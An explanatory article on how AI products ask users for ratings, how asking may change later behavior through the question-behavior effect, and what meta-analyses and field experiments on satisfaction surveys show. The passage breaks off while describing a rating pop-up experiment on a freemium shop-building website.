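# How asking users for ratings changes the interactions AI feedback systems measure

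## How AI products ask for ratings, and how asking can alter the data

Companies that run AI assistants collect ratings from users. A user may press a thumbs-up under an answer, pick the better of two answers, or score a whole session when prompted. The companies use the ratings to judge how well a model works and often to train later models. But measuring people can change them, an effect that social scientists call reactivity. A question about satisfaction may alter what a user thinks of the assistant, what the user does next and how the user answers the following question, so the ratings may reflect the effects of asking as well as the quality of the product.

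Microsoft distinguishes two kinds of feedback in its guidance for designers of AI systems. Explicit feedback is information that a user gives on purpose to improve the system, such as a star rating or a comment. Implicit feedback is information that the system gathers from what users do. For example, designers may take copying an answer as a sign of satisfaction and rephrasing the same question as a sign of dissatisfaction. Explicit feedback is unprompted when users give it on their own initiative. It can also follow a rating request, which is a prompt that the product shows, unasked, inviting the user to rate something.

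Some researchers prefer implicit feedback because they can collect it without asking users for it. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) searched existing chat logs for signs of approval and complaint, reasoning that asking users directly can be disruptive.

### The main forms

The most familiar device is a pair of thumbs buttons that stays visible under each answer. ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini all have one, and Gemini's buttons are labeled "Good response" and "Bad response". According to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*, the company attaches the associated conversation to the rating, has trained staff review such feedback, and keeps what they review for up to three years. For Claude's commercial products, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says the company stores the whole related conversation for up to five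 years and may train on it. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, rating a ChatGPT answer may put the entire conversation into the training data even if the user has opted out of training.

Few people press the rating buttons. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, examined nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant that Google's developers use. The 372 developers in the sample produced about 36,000 turns of conversation and rated about 200 of them, or 0.6%. About 2% of conversations included a rating. The researchers attributed the low rate to users' unwillingness to interrupt their work. When they had a language model classify the tone of the developers' prompts instead, they found a positive or negative signal in about 8% of turns.

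A thumbs-down often leads to a follow-up question. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) traces how OpenAI changed this step in ChatGPT. In May 2023, pressing either thumb opened a free-text box; a year later, pressing thumbs-down brought up a set of categories to choose from. The follow-up is a hybrid, since the user starts the exchange and the product then asks for more. It can also make criticism more work than praise. SAP's *AI User Feedback* recommends a pattern to designers of business software in which one tap submits a thumbs-up, while a thumbs-down can open a second screen with reasons to select and a "Submit" button. A mildly displeased user in a hurry has some reason to give up halfway.

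In a side-by-side choice, the product generates two answers to the same prompt and the user picks one. Google runs a version called Inline Preference Voting in AI Studio, its workbench for developers. Google's *Feedback* says that users might "occasionally" see such a comparison, and that the company records both answers along with the choice. ChatGPT has introduced its comparisons with the words "You're giving feedback on a new version of ChatGPT", followed by a question about which response the user prefers.

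In a session survey, users rate a stretch of work rather than a single answer. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks "How is Claude doing this session?", and Anthropic's *Data usage* documents the survey in unusual detail. Anthropic records only the rating, without the transcript, inputs or outputs, and counts "Dismiss" as a response. After the rating, Claude Code may also ask whether Anthropic can look at the session transcript. "Yes" uploads the transcript and the raw session log, which Anthropic keeps for up to six months. "No" sends nothing, and "Don't ask again" also stops this follow-up in later sessions. Anthropic says it does not train on any of these responses, including the transcripts.

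Users can turn off the survey by setting the variable `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_FEEDBACK_SURVEY` to 1, or change how often it appears by setting `feedbackSurveyRate` to a probability between 0 and 1. Turning off telemetry, the automatic reporting of usage data, also disables the survey. The survey is on by default even for customers who reach Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services, where Anthropic's error reporting is normally off. These settings affect whose ratings are collected, since a company that blocks telemetry on principle contributes none, whatever its programmers think of the product.

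Every product that asks for ratings has an asking policy, a rule for which users to ask, when and how often. Kapa's *User satisfaction* describes a simple one for an assistant that companies embed in their websites. Each question a user types has a 4% chance of triggering a survey with a scale from 1 to 5. A user who receives the survey doesn't get another during a cool-down period of 30 days. Quickchat AI's *Conversation Rating* describes requests triggered by the second AI message, 30 minutes of inactivity, or the user closing the chat window. Anthropic lets business customers survey their own staff inside Claude. According to its *Create surveys for your organization*, the survey card appears at a natural break in the work, each person sees a given survey once, and dismissing the card declines the survey.

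Makers of AI products use ratings to monitor quality, to compare versions of a model and, where their terms allow it, to train models. As an example of training, Cooper and Zafiroglu cite OpenAI, which combined ChatGPT users' feedback on false answers with other labeled comparisons to train reward models (models that predict what people will prefer). These reward models helped make GPT-4 less likely than GPT-3.5 to make things up.

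### Exposure, selection and the effect of answering

Four letters are enough to describe what happens when a product shows a rating request.

- *A* is 1 if the product asks the user for a rating and 0 if it does not.
- *R* is 1 if the user answers the request and 0 if the user dismisses or ignores it.
- *F* is the rating the user gives. After a request, it exists only when *R* = 1.
- *Y* is some later behavior, such as whether the user comes back the next day.

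Each user has two possible values of *Y*. *Y*(1) is what the user would do after a request, and *Y*(0) is what the same user would do without one. Nobody can observe both, because the product either shows the request or does not. (Other authors assign the letters differently. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, use *R* and *F* much as here, but their *Y* is the true quality of an answer.)

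A programmer might spend an hour with a coding assistant on a failing test, trying two fixes that don't work before a third does. As she is about to type her next instruction, a question appears asking how the session is going.

The request makes her stop and look back over the hour, which she would not otherwise have done. She may notice how much of it she spent on the two bad fixes, or she may feel pleased that the work is finished. Either way, her view of the assistant may change before she clicks anything, and the change may last even if she closes the question without answering. The exposure effect, *Y*(1) − *Y*(0), is the total difference that seeing the request makes to her later behavior, whether or not she answers.

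She has a free moment and answers. Ten minutes earlier, in the middle of the second failure, she would have dismissed the question, and a colleague who is still hunting a bug does dismiss it. The company therefore receives a rating only from the person whose test passed. This selection would distort the average rating even if the request had no effect on anyone. In the notation, users with *R* = 1 may differ from users with *R* = 0 in *Y*(0), what they would have done anyway.

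Selection can also bias ratings downward. Morandi and Viswanathan argue that dissatisfied users are more likely to rate an AI system, and they cite a deployment where estimated quality was 34% from raw feedback and 83% after correction. The 83% figure depends on the correction being right, so the comparison is better evidence that the selection effect can be large than of its exact size.

The programmer gives a favorable rating, which turns her vague impression of the session into a stated opinion. The next morning she hesitates between this assistant and a rival, remembers that she called this one good, and opens it again. This is an effect of answering the question, not just seeing it. Suppose she would have chosen the rival without the survey, so *Y*(0) = 0 and *Y*(1) = 1. The company's records show a good rating followed by a return visit. An analyst would naturally conclude that satisfied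 users come back, although in her case the survey caused the visit.

For a whole population, the quantity of interest is the average exposure effect, written E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0)], where E stands for the average over users. It has two parts. Let *p* be the share of users who would answer if asked. Then:

average exposure effect = *p* × (average effect on those who would answer) + (1 − *p*) × (average effect on those who would not)

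A rating request can affect everyone who sees it, and answering can further affect those who respond. Usually, far more people don't answer than do. On the film site MovieLens, for instance, users left 98.8% of rating prompts unanswered. Suppose, hypothetically, that a product asks 1,000 users for a rating and 20 answer. If the request makes those 20 more likely to return by 10 percentage points, but the interruption makes the other 980 less likely to return by one point, the product gains about two return visits from people who answered and loses about ten from people who didn't.

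Two easy comparisons do not reliably estimate this average. The first compares users who answered with users who saw the request and did not answer. Any gap in their later behavior mixes selection with the effect of answering, and a company cannot separate the two from its records alone. The second compares users who saw a request with users who did not, which works only if chance decided who saw it. Kapa's policy randomizes by question, giving each one a 4% chance of triggering the survey, so users who ask more questions are more likely to see it. The chance of having seen it is 4% after one question, about 34% after ten (1 − 0.96¹⁰), and about 87% after fifty. Heavy users therefore make up a disproportionate share of those asked, and they would tend to come back more often anyway. To estimate the exposure effect cleanly, a company has to assign *A* at random to whole users and show some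 of them no requests.

### Why a button and a pop-up should differ

A thumbs button takes no time unless the user chooses to press it, and some users never notice it. Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Among the 78 respondents who reported giving no feedback through the interface and gave a reason, the most common reason, at 34.6%, was that they did not know about the option. The sample leaned toward people who do give feedback, because the researchers sought them out, so the figure may understate how many ordinary users overlook the buttons. A button that people don't notice is unlikely to change their behavior much, so the exposure effect of thumbs buttons should be small. It may not be zero, because a row of thumbs under every answer could remind some users that the answers are there to be judged.

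A pop-up appears at a time set by the product and takes some attention from everyone who sees it, including those who close it at once. How much attention it takes depends on the design. SAP's guideline distinguishes an "intrusive" flow, in which an overlay blocks the screen until the user deals with the request, from one in which the user can keep scrolling behind the request. It also advises against requesting feedback several times for the same AI experience. Timing matters too. Anthropic's staff surveys appear during a pause between tasks or at the end of a reply, whereas Quickchat AI's prompt appears after the second AI message, when a visitor may still be explaining the problem.

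The side-by-side choice can be even more intrusive, because the request can stand between the user and the answer. In a post on OpenAI's community forum, *Incorrect use of UI/UX when choosing "Which response do you prefer?"*, a programmer complained that the whole of each answer was clickable, so he or she couldn't copy the code and test it before voting. A user who votes under those conditions is guessing which code will run. In another post, *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, a user objected to doing unpaid testing and reported deleting the chat whenever the comparison appeared. In the notation, that user has *A* = 1, *R* = 0, no *F*, and a *Y* that the request plainly changed. Two forum posts don't show how common such reactions are, but a company that looked only at the votes would not learn of them.

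Buttons and pop-ups should also attract different raters. People need a motive to press a thumbs button unprompted, and Microsoft warns in its guidance that users with moderate views may stay silent. A pop-up reaches those users and makes answering easy, so its ratings may come closer to ordinary opinion, but it favors people who are free when it appears. For privacy, a programmer working on confidential code may avoid a thumbs button that would share the conversation, yet be willing to answer Claude Code's session question, which records only the rating. Average ratings from buttons and pop-ups may therefore differ even when the same people use the same model in the same week.

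## How much questions change behavior, and why they might

Research on how asking changes people began with questions about the future. In *On the self-erasing nature of errors of prediction* (1980), the psychologist Steven Sherman asked one group of people to predict whether they would do something, then compared their behavior with that of a group who had made no prediction. The acts included giving to a charity and singing "The Star-Spangled Banner" over the telephone. *The question-behaviour effect* (Wilding, Conner and colleagues, 2016) reports that 31% of the people who had made a prediction did the socially desirable thing, compared with 4% of those who had not. For socially undesirable behavior, the figures were 40% with a prediction and 68% without. Sherman called the errors self-erasing because people overestimated how well they would behave, then behaved better than they otherwise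 would have.

In 1993 Vicki Morwitz, Eric Johnson and David Schmittlein tested the idea in marketing, where companies routinely ask consumers what they plan to buy. They asked about a whole category of product, such as how likely the person was to buy a car. As Morwitz and Fitzsimons recount in *The Mere-Measurement Effect* (2004), consumers who answered the question went on to buy significantly more cars and personal computers than consumers who had not. Repeated questions raised purchases among people who thought well of the product and lowered them among people who did not. A follow-up in 1996 found that the general question also affected which brand people chose. People who already used a brand became more likely to buy it again, while people new to the category tended to choose the best-selling brands.

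Psychologists working in Sherman's tradition called the phenomenon self-prophecy, and marketing researchers called it the mere-measurement effect. Both are now called the question-behavior effect, a change in a person's behavior caused by asking them about that behavior or about related attitudes.

### The size of the effect

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments into a weighted average. To put different outcomes on one scale, researchers use the standardized mean difference, or *d*. This is the difference in average outcome between the group that was asked the question and the group that was not, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary).

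Five meta-analyses found average effects between 0.06 and 0.28. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The impact of asking intention or self-prediction questions on subsequent behaviour*, pooled 116 published tests and found *d* = 0.24. Spangenberg, Kareklas and colleagues (2016), in *A Meta-Analytic Synthesis of the Question-Behavior Effect*, included unpublished work and reported a correlation of 0.137, which Wilding and colleagues convert to *d* = 0.28. Wilding and colleagues' own review covered a wider range of questions, including some about satisfaction and past behavior, and found 0.14. Rodrigues, O'Brien and French (2015), in *The question–behavior effect*, included only randomized trials on health and found 0.09. Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020), in *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, updated that review with ten newer trials, and the average fell to 0.06.

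These numbers are hard to picture. When the behavior is something a person either does or does not do, a standard approximation converts *d* into a change in the odds, meaning the chance that the person acts divided by the chance that the person does not:

log odds ratio = *d* × π/√3 ≈ 1.81 × *d*

The formula treats the yes-or-no act as the result of a hidden inclination that follows a standard logistic distribution across people. That distribution has a standard deviation of π/√3, so a shift of *d* standard deviations changes the log odds of the act by *d* × π/√3.

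Suppose that 12% of users would buy a subscription if they were asked nothing. Their odds of buying are 0.12/0.88, or 0.136. An effect of 0.24 gives a log odds ratio of 0.435 and an odds ratio of 1.55, which raises the odds to 0.211. The probability is then 0.211/1.211, or 17.4%, so the question adds 5.4 percentage points. The last column of the table repeats this calculation for each review.

| Review | What it pooled | Average *d* (95% confidence interval) | Share who act, from a base of 12% |
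|---|---|---|---|
| Spangenberg and colleagues | 104 studies, published and unpublished | 0.28 (0.24 to 0.32) | 18.5% |
| Wood and colleagues | 116 published tests of intention and prediction questions | 0.24 (0.18 to 0.30) | 17.4% |
| Wilding and colleagues | 94 tests of many kinds of question | 0.14 (0.11 to 0.18) | 15.0% |
| Rodrigues and colleagues | 33 randomized comparisons on health | 0.09 (0.04 to 0.13) | 13.8% |
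| Miles and colleagues | 43 randomized comparisons on health | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.09) | 13.2% |

The gain in percentage points depends on the base rate. An effect of 0.06 would raise a behavior from 50% to 52.7%, but from 2% to only about 2.2%. Sherman's increase from 4% to 31% was unusually large. By the same formula, it corresponds to a *d* of about 1.3, more than five times the average that Wood and colleagues found.

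### Why the reviews disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from which experiments each team included. In Wood and colleagues' review, the effect averaged 0.38 in laboratory studies and 0.17 in field studies, and 0.31 among students and 0.12 among other people. Laboratory participants may try to please the experimenter, and they have little time to forget the question, since 91% of the laboratory tests measured behavior straight after asking, compared with 4% of the field tests. Wood and colleagues put the effect between 0.10 and 0.20 for field trials with unpaid adults who were not students. That range is close to Wilding and colleagues' estimate, and it is the most relevant figure in Wood and colleagues' review for a commercial product.

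How researchers define behavior also matters. For some of their studies, Spangenberg and colleagues counted a stated intention or a written commitment as behavior. They also found larger effects when participants reported their own conduct (a correlation of 0.175) than when researchers observed it (0.116). People who have predicted that they will floss have an extra reason to say later that they did.

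Studies also differ in how they treat people who receive a questionnaire and never return it. A researcher can compare everyone who was sent the questionnaire (*A* = 1) with everyone who was not (*A* = 0), or can include only the recipients who replied (*R* = 1) in the first group. Wilding and colleagues found seven studies that reported both analyses. The average effect was 0.08 with all recipients included and 0.42 with only those who replied. Part of that gap may be real, because a questionnaire is unlikely to change people who throw it away unread. But this could explain the whole gap only if about one recipient in five replied, and in three large blood-donation trials between half and four-fifths replied. The rest is probably selection, because people who return a form about cancer screening are the sort of people who would go for screening anyway.

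In a commentary titled *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016) compared their own review with one by Wood and colleagues that categorized behaviors differently. Wood and colleagues had reported an effect of 0.29 on health behavior, about three times the 0.09 in the other review, but they had classed blood donation as prosocial and some unhealthy behavior as risky. When Rodrigues and colleagues sorted their own trials the same way, their average for health rose to 0.14, so classification explains part of the gap. They suspect that non-randomized studies also inflated the average in Wood's larger review.

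Wilding and colleagues found some evidence for that suspicion. The average effect was 0.07 in randomized trials and 0.20 in non-randomized ones. They also graded every study for risk of bias, based on criteria such as whether participants knew which group they were in and whether the researchers reported all their outcomes. The average effect was 0.07 in the 27 studies with a low risk on every criterion and 0.20 in the other 67.

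### Missing studies and registered trials

Researchers can easily add a question to a larger experiment, and they may never report it if it has no effect. The published record would then overstate the effect. One correction, called trim and fill, uses any lopsidedness in the spread of results to estimate how many weak or negative ones are missing, then recalculates the average as if they were included. Wood and colleagues estimated that 18 results were missing, and their average dropped from 0.24 to 0.15. For Wilding and colleagues, the estimate was 20, and the average dropped from 0.14 to 0.08.

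Trim and fill can only guess at the results of missing studies. Preregistration is a better safeguard because researchers publish their plan before collecting data, so others can notice if the results never appear. Rodrigues and colleagues found only one preregistered trial among 41. By the 2020 update, the pooled comparison included six, with about 59,000 participants. Miles and colleagues calculated an average effect of −0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.04) for those six, compared with 0.09 for the 37 trials without preregistration. From a base of 12%, the interval for the preregistered trials runs from a decrease of 1.3 percentage points to an increase of 0.8.

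Two-thirds of those 59,000 people took part in one British trial of bowel-cancer screening. O'Carroll and colleagues (2015) sent 19,604 people the standard letter announcing that a screening test was due, and another 19,934 the same letter with a questionnaire about their views of screening and whether they intended to take part. The questionnaire made no difference to screening uptake over six months. A second preregistered trial by O'Carroll and others, with about 4,600 people, found no effect of similar questions on registration as an organ donor.

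These are the most trustworthy experiments available, but they are a narrow test. Both of O'Carroll's questionnaires asked people how much they would regret not acting, and Wood and colleagues had found unusually small effects in studies with such questions. The results of the six preregistered trials also varied more than chance would explain, as expected when their subjects range from student drinking to health checks. Miles and colleagues conclude that the effect is probably genuine, "albeit small and inconsistently found", but concede that publication bias could have produced it. Together, the five reviews suggest that an intention question has an average effect between zero and about 0.1 outside the laboratory. In the subscription example, that would be at most two additional buyers per hundred users.

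Even when people change their behavior after a survey, the questions may not be the cause. In 2008 Godin and colleagues found that a questionnaire about giving blood increased donations, and the increase was still present a year later. Rodrigues and colleagues point out that the experimenters had also sent reminders and thank-you notes, and that two later trials without reminders found no effect. Wilding and colleagues explain one of those later results differently, noting that its participants were new donors while those in 2008 were experienced. Nobody knows whether a questionnaire does more than a plain reminder would, and Rodrigues and colleagues call this the key comparison still to be made. The same doubt applies to a company's email survey, since the email reminds people that the product exists, but it applies less to a pop-up inside a chat, where the user is already present.

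Longer questionnaires do not seem to change behavior more than short ones. Wood and colleagues found no link between the number of questions and the size of the effect, although most of their studies used a single intention or prediction question. Rodrigues and colleagues pooled five trials that compared heavier with lighter questioning and found a difference of 0.02, with an interval (−0.28 to 0.33) too wide to rule out a difference in either direction. Still, these results give no reason to assume that a rating request is harmless because it is brief.

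### Attitudes that come to mind more easily

The most studied explanation in marketing is that a question brings a person's attitude to mind, which gives that attitude more influence on their next choice. Asking should then push people in whichever direction they already lean.

Morwitz and Fitzsimons tested this with 285 American students and five Canadian candy bars not sold in the United States. The students read a mock newspaper article that twice mentioned one of the bars, Sweet Marie. They then studied ratings of all five and reported their attitudes. Some explained in writing how they felt about Caramilk, which students generally liked, and others did the same for Coffee Crisp, which students generally did not like. Everyone then divided 100 points among the bars to show which they intended to buy, and chose one to keep.

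The experimenters varied when they asked students a general question about how likely they would be to try a Canadian candy bar. The question named no brand and recommended nothing. Some students answered it right after the article, when it could only make a brand name more memorable. Others answered it after the writing task, when it could strengthen an attitude, or after dividing the points, when it could strengthen an intention. A control group never saw it. Students who answered the question were more likely than the control group to choose a bar they viewed favorably and could readily recall, and less likely to choose one they viewed unfavorably.

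Other evidence is mixed. If asking makes attitudes more accessible, people should report them faster afterward. Some experiments have found this, but at least two have not. In a 2014 experiment, faster recall accounted for the effect of asking about healthy eating on the choice of a snack, but the study had only 127 participants, and Miles and colleagues gave it 12 out of 14 points for risk of bias. Accessibility also doesn't easily explain effects that appear months later, because an attitude that a question brought to mind in January should have faded long before a blood donation in December.

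Few studies had timed people's responses, so Wood and colleagues used a substitute measure. Raters judged how favorable each sample's attitude was likely to be, and the researchers multiplied that rating by the share of people who had answered. Higher scores were associated with larger effects, but the link was barely significant (*p* = 0.047) and disappeared once they controlled for other features of the studies. Spangenberg and colleagues derived eight predictions from the attitude explanation and found support for two.

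### Acting consistently with an answer

Researchers since Sherman have mostly attributed the effect to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with their beliefs. When someone is asked whether she will recycle, she thinks both that she should and that she often hasn't. The contrast is unpleasant, and recycling next time relieves it. If this explanation is right, questions should change behavior most when they ask about things people feel they ought to do.

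The best-known test, by Spangenberg and others in 2003, used self-affirmation, an exercise known to reduce dissonance. Self-affirmation weakened the effect of the question, as it should if dissonance causes the effect. But in another study from the same year, questions had no greater effect on people with a strong preference for consistency than on anyone else.

If dissonance explains the effect, paying people to fill in a form should weaken it, because payment gives them an outside reason for answering and so less dissonance about their answers. Wilding and colleagues describe an experiment in which 97.8% of people returned a bowel-screening kit after an unpaid questionnaire about screening, against 94.3% when the questionnaire came with an offer of £5 and 94.5% after an unrelated questionnaire. That fits the theory well. But in the studies that Wood and colleagues pooled, effects were larger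 when participants were paid (0.36) than when they were not (0.19). The two findings are in tension, though the reversal may be because paid studies were more often laboratory studies.

The two large reviews disagree about whether a desire for consistency explains the effect. Wood and colleagues had raters estimate how uncomfortable participants would feel if they didn't act as they had said they would, and found that these ratings did not predict the size of the effect. Spangenberg and colleagues confirmed seven of the twelve predictions they had derived from consistency theories, the best result for any explanation.

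### Imagining the act

To predict whether they will do something, people have to picture doing it. Sherman suggested that picturing the act leaves a mental script that they follow when the occasion comes. In a later version of this explanation, the rehearsal makes the decision feel easier the second time, and people mistake this ease for a real inclination. If either explanation is right, the effect should be larger when the act is easy to picture and when the question closely matches the later choice.

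Janiszewski and Chandon (2007) tested whether the question has to match the behavior, using a new brand of ice cream. They asked some participants whether they intended to buy that brand, asked others about two new brands or about ice cream in general, and asked a control group nothing. Only the question about the single brand changed behavior. Levav and Fitzsimons (2006) tested whether the effect depends on how easily people can imagine the behavior, by changing the question's wording. People who disliked fatty food responded more strongly to a question about avoiding it than to one about eating it, presumably because they could imagine avoiding it more easily.

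Neither result held up well across the wider literature. Wood and colleagues found smaller effects for acts that their raters judged easier to imagine, the opposite of the prediction, and found that a close match between question and behavior made no difference. Spangenberg and colleagues also found no benefit from a close match, although all four theories they examined implied one. They confirmed two of seven predictions for this explanation, including that questions have more effect on unfamiliar behavior.

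### A question that nobody takes for persuasion

People discount an advertisement because they recognize it as an attempt to influence them. A survey question appears only to collect information, so they may not guard against it. If so, the effect should occur without conscious thought and weaken when a question starts to look like pressure.

Fitzsimons and Williams (2000) tested whether questions change choices automatically or through deliberate thinking, and Spangenberg and colleagues cite their results as evidence that the process is automatic. The closest test of the effect of pressure in the meta-analyses involves questions about regret, such as how sorry people would be if they failed to give blood, which are a fairly transparent nudge. In the review by Wood and colleagues, the ten tests that included such questions had an average effect of 0.08, compared with 0.26 for the other 106,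 and the researchers suggest that participants felt manipulated. But only studies of health and prosocial behavior used these questions, and the difference faded in an analysis that allowed for other features of the studies. Neither large review scored the pressure explanation separately, so it remains plausible but poorly tested.

### Why the two large reviews reach different verdicts

Wood and colleagues found little support for any of the explanations they tested. Spangenberg and colleagues concluded that several processes contribute, chiefly the wish to be consistent and a motivational process in which a question creates an intention that stays active until the person fulfills it. Five of the ten tests of the motivational account supported it.

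The scores are weaker evidence than they seem because Spangenberg and colleagues tested the theories indirectly. They worked out what each theory implied about features of the experiments, such as the wording of the question, and checked whether effects were larger where the theory predicted. They did not measure discomfort or motivation. Several theories often made the same prediction, so one finding could count for more than one of them. Two of the five successes for motivation were null results. In one, the theory implied that delay should not matter, and the effect of delay in their data was not statistically significant, although the average effects mostly shrank as time passed. Wood and colleagues and Wilding and colleagues both found that effects do fade.

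Spangenberg and colleagues also tested one feature at a time, which can mislead when features tend to occur together. They found that prediction questions ("Will you do it?") work better than intention questions ("Do you intend to?"), and counted this as support for the consistency and motivation theories. Wood and colleagues found the same difference, but noticed that every study with only intention questions took place in the field and that most measured behavior after a long delay, so the weaker results may have had nothing to do with wording.

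The teams even drew opposite conclusions from their results on purchases. Spangenberg and colleagues found smaller effects on buying than on personal welfare behaviors, such as exercise, and took this as support for the consistency theory, since people feel they ought to exercise. Wood and colleagues found larger effects on buying than on helping others, and took this as evidence against the theory.

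The conclusion that discomfort doesn't explain the effect rests largely on raters' guesses about what participants in old experiments probably felt. If those guesses measured discomfort poorly, they would fail to predict anything even if discomfort were the true cause. The meta-analyses are much better evidence of how large the effect is than of why it happens.

### From intentions to ratings

In almost all of this research, the questions are about something people might do. A request for a thumbs-up is about an answer the user has already read, and it doesn't mention any future action. Wood and colleagues excluded questions about satisfaction and past behavior, so their average doesn't directly measure the effect of asking for ratings. Wilding and colleagues included five tests of satisfaction questions, drawn from a small literature of field experiments on customers, and found an average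 effect of 0.16, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.32. From a base rate of 12%, that interval corresponds to a rate between 12.0% and 19.6%.

Some of these explanations apply to ratings better than others. Judging an answer could well bring users' attitudes toward the assistant to mind, which would make satisfied users a little more likely to return and dissatisfied users a little less likely. A company looking only at the average might see no change, because the two effects could cancel out. The dissonance explanation fits less well, because few people feel guilty about not using a chatbot. Rating the last answer also doesn't require users to imagine asking another question, unless the request also asks whether they would use the product again.

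A rating request can also interrupt people, unlike a mailed questionnaire. Spangenberg and colleagues note that asking reduced the later behavior in one set of experiments, where researchers stopped shoppers on their way into a supermarket. They suggest that people may resent being interrupted when they are already doing something. A pop-up in the middle of a conversation is more like stopping a shopper than like sending a letter about blood donation.

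## What satisfaction surveys and rating pop-ups do to later use and purchases

The closest evidence on rating requests comes from companies that surveyed some customers but not others and compared what the two groups did next. *The Scope and Persistence of Mere-Measurement Effects* (Dholakia and Morwitz, 2002) reports one of the earliest of these experiments, run at a financial services firm. The researchers randomly assigned households to either a telephone satisfaction survey or an unsurveyed control group. For the next year, the firm sent neither group any surveys or marketing.

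*Customer satisfaction*, a doctoral thesis on the same subject (Queirós de Almeida, 2021), reports the main results. Households that answered the survey held 5.45 accounts on average, compared with 3.39 in the control group. Of the households that answered, 6.6% left the firm, compared with 16.4% of the control group, and they were worth $107.80 a month to the firm, compared with $97.20. The effects grew for months and were still present a year after the survey.

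These gaps probably overstate the survey's effect, because the comparison leaves out the households that did not answer. A family about to move its money elsewhere has little reason to spend ten minutes on the phone with its bank. Suppose the survey had no effect, half the households answered, and those households would have left at a rate of 6.6% anyway. If the other half left at a rate of 26.2%, the whole group would match the control group's 16.4%. Anderson, Hansen and Tripathi (2007), in *Measuring the Mere Measurement Effect in Non-Experimental Field Settings*, point out that the households that answered already had more accounts before the survey. Dholakia and Morwitz adjusted for that difference but could not adjust for anything missing from the firm's records.

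*The Impact of Survey Participation on Subsequent Customer Behavior* (Borle and colleagues, 2007) found a similar pattern at an American automotive services firm that surveyed one group of customers and not another. Over the following year, survey participants bought more services, used more promotions, spent more and returned sooner. The researchers concluded that differences in who chose to respond could not explain the whole pattern. They estimated that the effect was larger for people with newer cars and smaller for long-standing customers, but these estimates assume that the survey caused the effect.

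### When a correction reverses the result

Anderson and colleagues tried to remove selection statistically rather than by running an experiment. They used the records of a catalog retailer that sold goods similar to books and CDs and regularly phoned customers to ask 17 questions, mostly about satisfaction and future purchases. In a sample of 19,733 customers, the 970 who had answered a survey at some point made an average of 0.61 purchases a year, compared with 0.47 for the rest.

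The retailer had phoned only people who had bought something in the previous 30 to 120 days, so frequent buyers were more likely to get a call. To allow for this, Anderson and colleagues modeled each customer's inclination to buy in a given month. In simplified form:

inclination to buy = *β* + *λ* × (1 if the customer has answered a survey, otherwise 0) + other factors

Here *β* is the customer's underlying tendency to buy, estimated from past purchases, and *λ* is the effect of answering. When the researchers assumed that everyone had the same *β*, answering a survey appeared to raise purchase frequency by 15%. When they let *β* differ between customers, answering appeared to lower it by 17.5%. When they also modeled who chooses to answer, the estimated decrease was 17.1%. Customers who answered also spent about 5% less per order, so their total spending fell by 21%.

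The decrease in purchase frequency was 19% among people who had been with the retailer for less than four months and 3% among the rest. Borle and colleagues had also found a stronger effect among newer customers, but in the opposite direction. Surveys may affect new customers more because their opinions of the company are less settled. If so, asking for a rating in a user's first week with a chatbot would have a larger effect, positive or negative, than asking in the second year.

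The negative estimate depends on Anderson and colleagues' model, which assumes that the call itself had no effect on customers who did not take part. Their result is better evidence that selection can reverse a conclusion than that surveys drive customers away.

### Surveys that open with praise

A company can avoid this selection problem by randomly varying the survey among people who have already agreed to answer. Bone, Lemon and colleagues (2016), in *Mere Measurement "Plus"*, tested this at an American chain of portrait studios, whose receipts invited customers to call a feedback line. They randomly assigned 7,260 callers to a survey that began by asking what had gone well during the visit, and 14,468 to the same survey without that question. Over the next year, the first group spent $143.16 per person, 8.25% more than the second group's $132.25. Adjusting for earlier spending, past ratings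 and local income reduced the difference from $10.91 to $7.78.

This is reasonable evidence that the content of a survey can change spending, though the paper has an unexplained error. Bone and colleagues report that the first group made 8.79% more purchases, but the averages they give, 2.60 and 2.03, differ by 28%. The study is weaker evidence of the effect of being surveyed at all. Customers who did not call spent only about $62, but the chain gave callers a promotion for their next visit, and people who choose to call may already like the studio more.

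A second experiment included customers who received no survey. A software maker emailed a satisfaction survey to 60% of the people who had downloaded a free trial, and later sent everyone a code for 20% off. Bone and colleagues then tracked spending for 30 days:

| Group | Customers | Average spending |
|---|---|---|
| Received no survey | 10,628 | $0.17 |
| Received the survey but did not answer | 8,198 | $1.27 |
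| Answered the ordinary survey | 90 | $6.66 |
| Answered the survey that opened with praise | 96 | $8.85 |

Bone and colleagues attribute the first increase to being invited, the second to answering, and the third to recalling something good. The evidence for the third effect comes from very few sales. About 24 of the 186 people who answered (13%) bought the software, and the two versions of the survey did not differ significantly in how many people bought.

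The first step would matter most for rating requests, since it suggests that an invitation nobody answered increased spending more than sevenfold. But the researchers excluded people who had not opened the emails, and the survey group had one more email to open than the control group. The survey group was assigned 60% of users, so it should have been 50% larger than the control group. It ended up a fifth smaller, which means it lost at least 47% of its members. Those who remained open mail from a software company, and they were probably more interested in buying. Bone and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check whether people who opened the emails differed from those who did not.

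Queirós de Almeida's own experiment, at a Portuguese energy company, has the same weakness. In January 2020 the company withheld its satisfaction survey from 400 randomly chosen customers and emailed it to 1,832 others. A year later, customers who had opened the email and not answered were more profitable than the control group. But the control group had no survey email to open, so the comparison again sets people who read the company's mail against a mixture of people who do and people who don't. He also counted any result with a *p*-value up to 0.10 as significant, a lenient standard when testing several outcomes. (A *p*-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the survey had no effect.)

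### A rating pop-up on a freemium website

The experiment most like a rating request in an AI product took place on a website where people set up online shops. The basic service is free. Paid plans start at $12.95 a month and let shop owners complete sales on the site itself. The company has tens of millions of users and asked the researchers not to name it. *Please Rate Your Experience* (Perez, Zalmanson and Oestreicher-Singer, 2019) is an early account of the project.

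Once a new user had added at least one product to the shop, they saw a pop-up with a one-to-five-star rating scale and a comment box. They could close it by clicking "no thanks" or the "x" in the corner. A control group never saw the pop-up.

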